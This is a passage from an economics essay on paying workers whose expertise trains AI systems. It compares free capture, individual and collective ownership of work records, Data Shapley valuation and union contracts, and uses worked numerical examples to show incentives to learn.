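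Wolfe and Dangol think the expert work these firms envision looks precarious and resembles the experience of lower-paid gig workers. They studied how executives describe the future to potential customers and investors, which is weak evidence of how the experts will fare. People further down the same industry already have less security. The Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), based on a survey of 160 American data workers and 15 interviews, describes precarious work under complicated chains of contractors.

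This market works much like individual ownership, except that the people who lose may never meet the seller. Suppose 1,000 lawyers each have a skill worth 100 to any employer, and a laboratory can copy 60 of that value from any ten of them. If the laboratory sells the copy to every employer, the profession loses up to 60,000 in pay. But each lawyer expects that others will sell if she refuses, so the laboratory only has to pay ten people enough to cover their time, and the price doesn't reflect the profession's loss. Clients may gain from cheaper advice, so the sale could still benefit society as a whole.

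Contractors also find it harder to bargain together than employees do, because US antitrust law can treat independent contractors who agree on prices as a cartel.

### A right against "expertise theft"

Acemoglu and colleagues want the law to protect workers' expertise as a form of intellectual property. The proposal, "Discouraging expertise theft", is one of nine policy directions in their paper. They argue that leading firms expect to earn more from automating expertise than from tools that make it more valuable.

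The example shows why free capture could tilt that choice towards copying workers. When the firm owns the records and workers reveal everything, it gains 70 per worker from the AI, but only 20 of that is extra output and the other 50 comes out of wages. A tool that raised output by 40 and left workers their usual half would give the firm only 20, so the firm would choose to copy its workers even though the other tool would add twice as much output.

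One objection is that nobody can say what a worker's records are worth. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025), which argues that people who produce information should bargain over it together, draws on research into methods for estimating the value of data. One of them, Data Shapley, averages how much a contribution adds across every order in which contributions could arrive. In the three-worker example, the first worker's records raise AI quality from 0 to 120 and the others' records add nothing. Each worker is first in a third of the possible orders, so each gets credit for 40. Individual bargaining instead pays each worker as though her records always came last and added nothing.

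For a large model, such calculations are expensive and easy to dispute, but a contract may not need them. The actors' union avoided the problem by charging for the days of work that a replica replaces. A support centre could similarly pay for each problem the AI solves without a human agent, and the agents' union could decide how to divide the money.

Firms can also object that they supplied the software, the customers and much of the know-how. Cullen and colleagues concede that this makes a legal claim to ownership hard to define, because workers usually create the data with the firm's capital and intellectual property. But workers don't need full ownership. In the example, collective ownership gives them half of the output and the firm the other half. Under the actors' contract, the studio keeps the replica and the actor has a say over its use, so workers can have a right to consent and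 payment without a transfer of ownership.

Dividing the money among workers could be harder than winning it, as Cullen and colleagues also acknowledge. Suppose the AI can learn from only one of the three workers. Under individual ownership, she would earn 180 over the two periods, because the firm would have no AI without her. Her colleagues would earn 50 each. Under collective ownership, the three workers would earn 330 in total. An equal split would give her only 110, so she would oppose it. A split of 190 for her and 70 for each colleague would leave everyone better off than under individual ownership. But her colleagues could outvote her, and they may not agree that she is the one the AI learned from.

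Payment could also slow the spread of useful AI. A system that costs 15 per worker to build and adds 20 to output is worth building. But under collective ownership the firm gains only 10, so it will not build the system unless the workers agree to share the cost. Free capture can lead firms to build systems that cost more than they add to output, because a firm that gains 70 would spend 50 to get 20 of extra output. If workers can hide what they know, however, the firm gains only 2.5 from free capture, so free capture may slow AI more than payment would.

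Paying workers a fee for each use discourages a firm from using a system that costs little to run. A single payment avoids this problem, but it requires the firm and the workers to agree in advance on how useful the system will be.

Another difficulty is that firms can record workers elsewhere. Ajunwa argues that a borderless labour market without adequate international protections leaves workers vulnerable. Most of the support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues were in the Philippines, where an American right to payment would probably not have covered them. An agreement at one company also does little for workers with general skills if an outside supplier can train an AI on another company's staff and sell it to every employer. The actors' union has some protection against this because it bargains with the major studios as a group.

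### Paying for learning or only for handing over

A rule that gets workers to share everything may still give newcomers little reason to learn. Suppose one of the three workers is a newcomer who produces nothing unless she learns the job. The other two are already skilled and share everything, so the AI reaches 120 with or without her.

| Rule | Her pay if she learns | Her pay if she does not | What learning adds |
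|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Individual ownership | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Collective ownership, equal shares for everyone | 110 | 93 | 17 |
| Collective ownership, shares only for trained workers | 110 | 0 | 110 |

When everyone gets an equal share, the rule that pays skilled workers best gives the newcomer the least reason to become skilled. If she does not learn, the workers' joint income falls from 330 to 280, but she bears only a third of that loss, about 17. She will not learn if doing so costs her 30. In a group of 100 workers, she would gain only about 0.5 from learning.

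Equal shares are one way to get workers to reveal what they know, as Cullen and colleagues mention. To encourage learning as well, the group has to tie shares to skill, for example through a qualification or a higher rate for people who can handle harder cases. The actors' contract does this through the daily rate, which rises as an actor becomes more sought after and so raises the pay for her replica.

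Hourly expert work rewards a skill only while the worker is better at it than the AI. Esposito and Zhang model this for benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare AI systems. A test question is most informative when its difficulty is close to what the best systems can do. As the systems improve, questions that used to separate them become too easy, and replacing those questions takes people with rarer knowledge and costs more. A few top specialists could therefore become better paid while those who are merely competent lose this source of income.

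The recruiters for *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on real work tasks, required at least four years of experience and hired professionals who averaged 14. They also screened candidates with a video interview, a background check and a quiz. These professionals had learned their jobs long before anyone would pay them to write tests for AI, so the pay rewarded their skill but hadn't encouraged them to build it. For such pay to motivate a student starting now, the student would have to expect the work to exist in a decade and expect to be among the few people hired to do it.

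A newcomer can collect a completion bonus only if she becomes skilled before the system is finished. An intellectual property right would reward whoever first supplied a method, but someone who later learned the same method would have nothing new to sell. Both would therefore favour existing experts, unless the right also covered improvements to the system.

Paying workers to keep a system up to date gives newcomers a better reason to learn. In the earlier example of one copy serving ten posts, a credible promise of a 55 upkeep fee would be enough to make the newcomer learn, and the firm would still keep 265 of the 340 that her skill adds.
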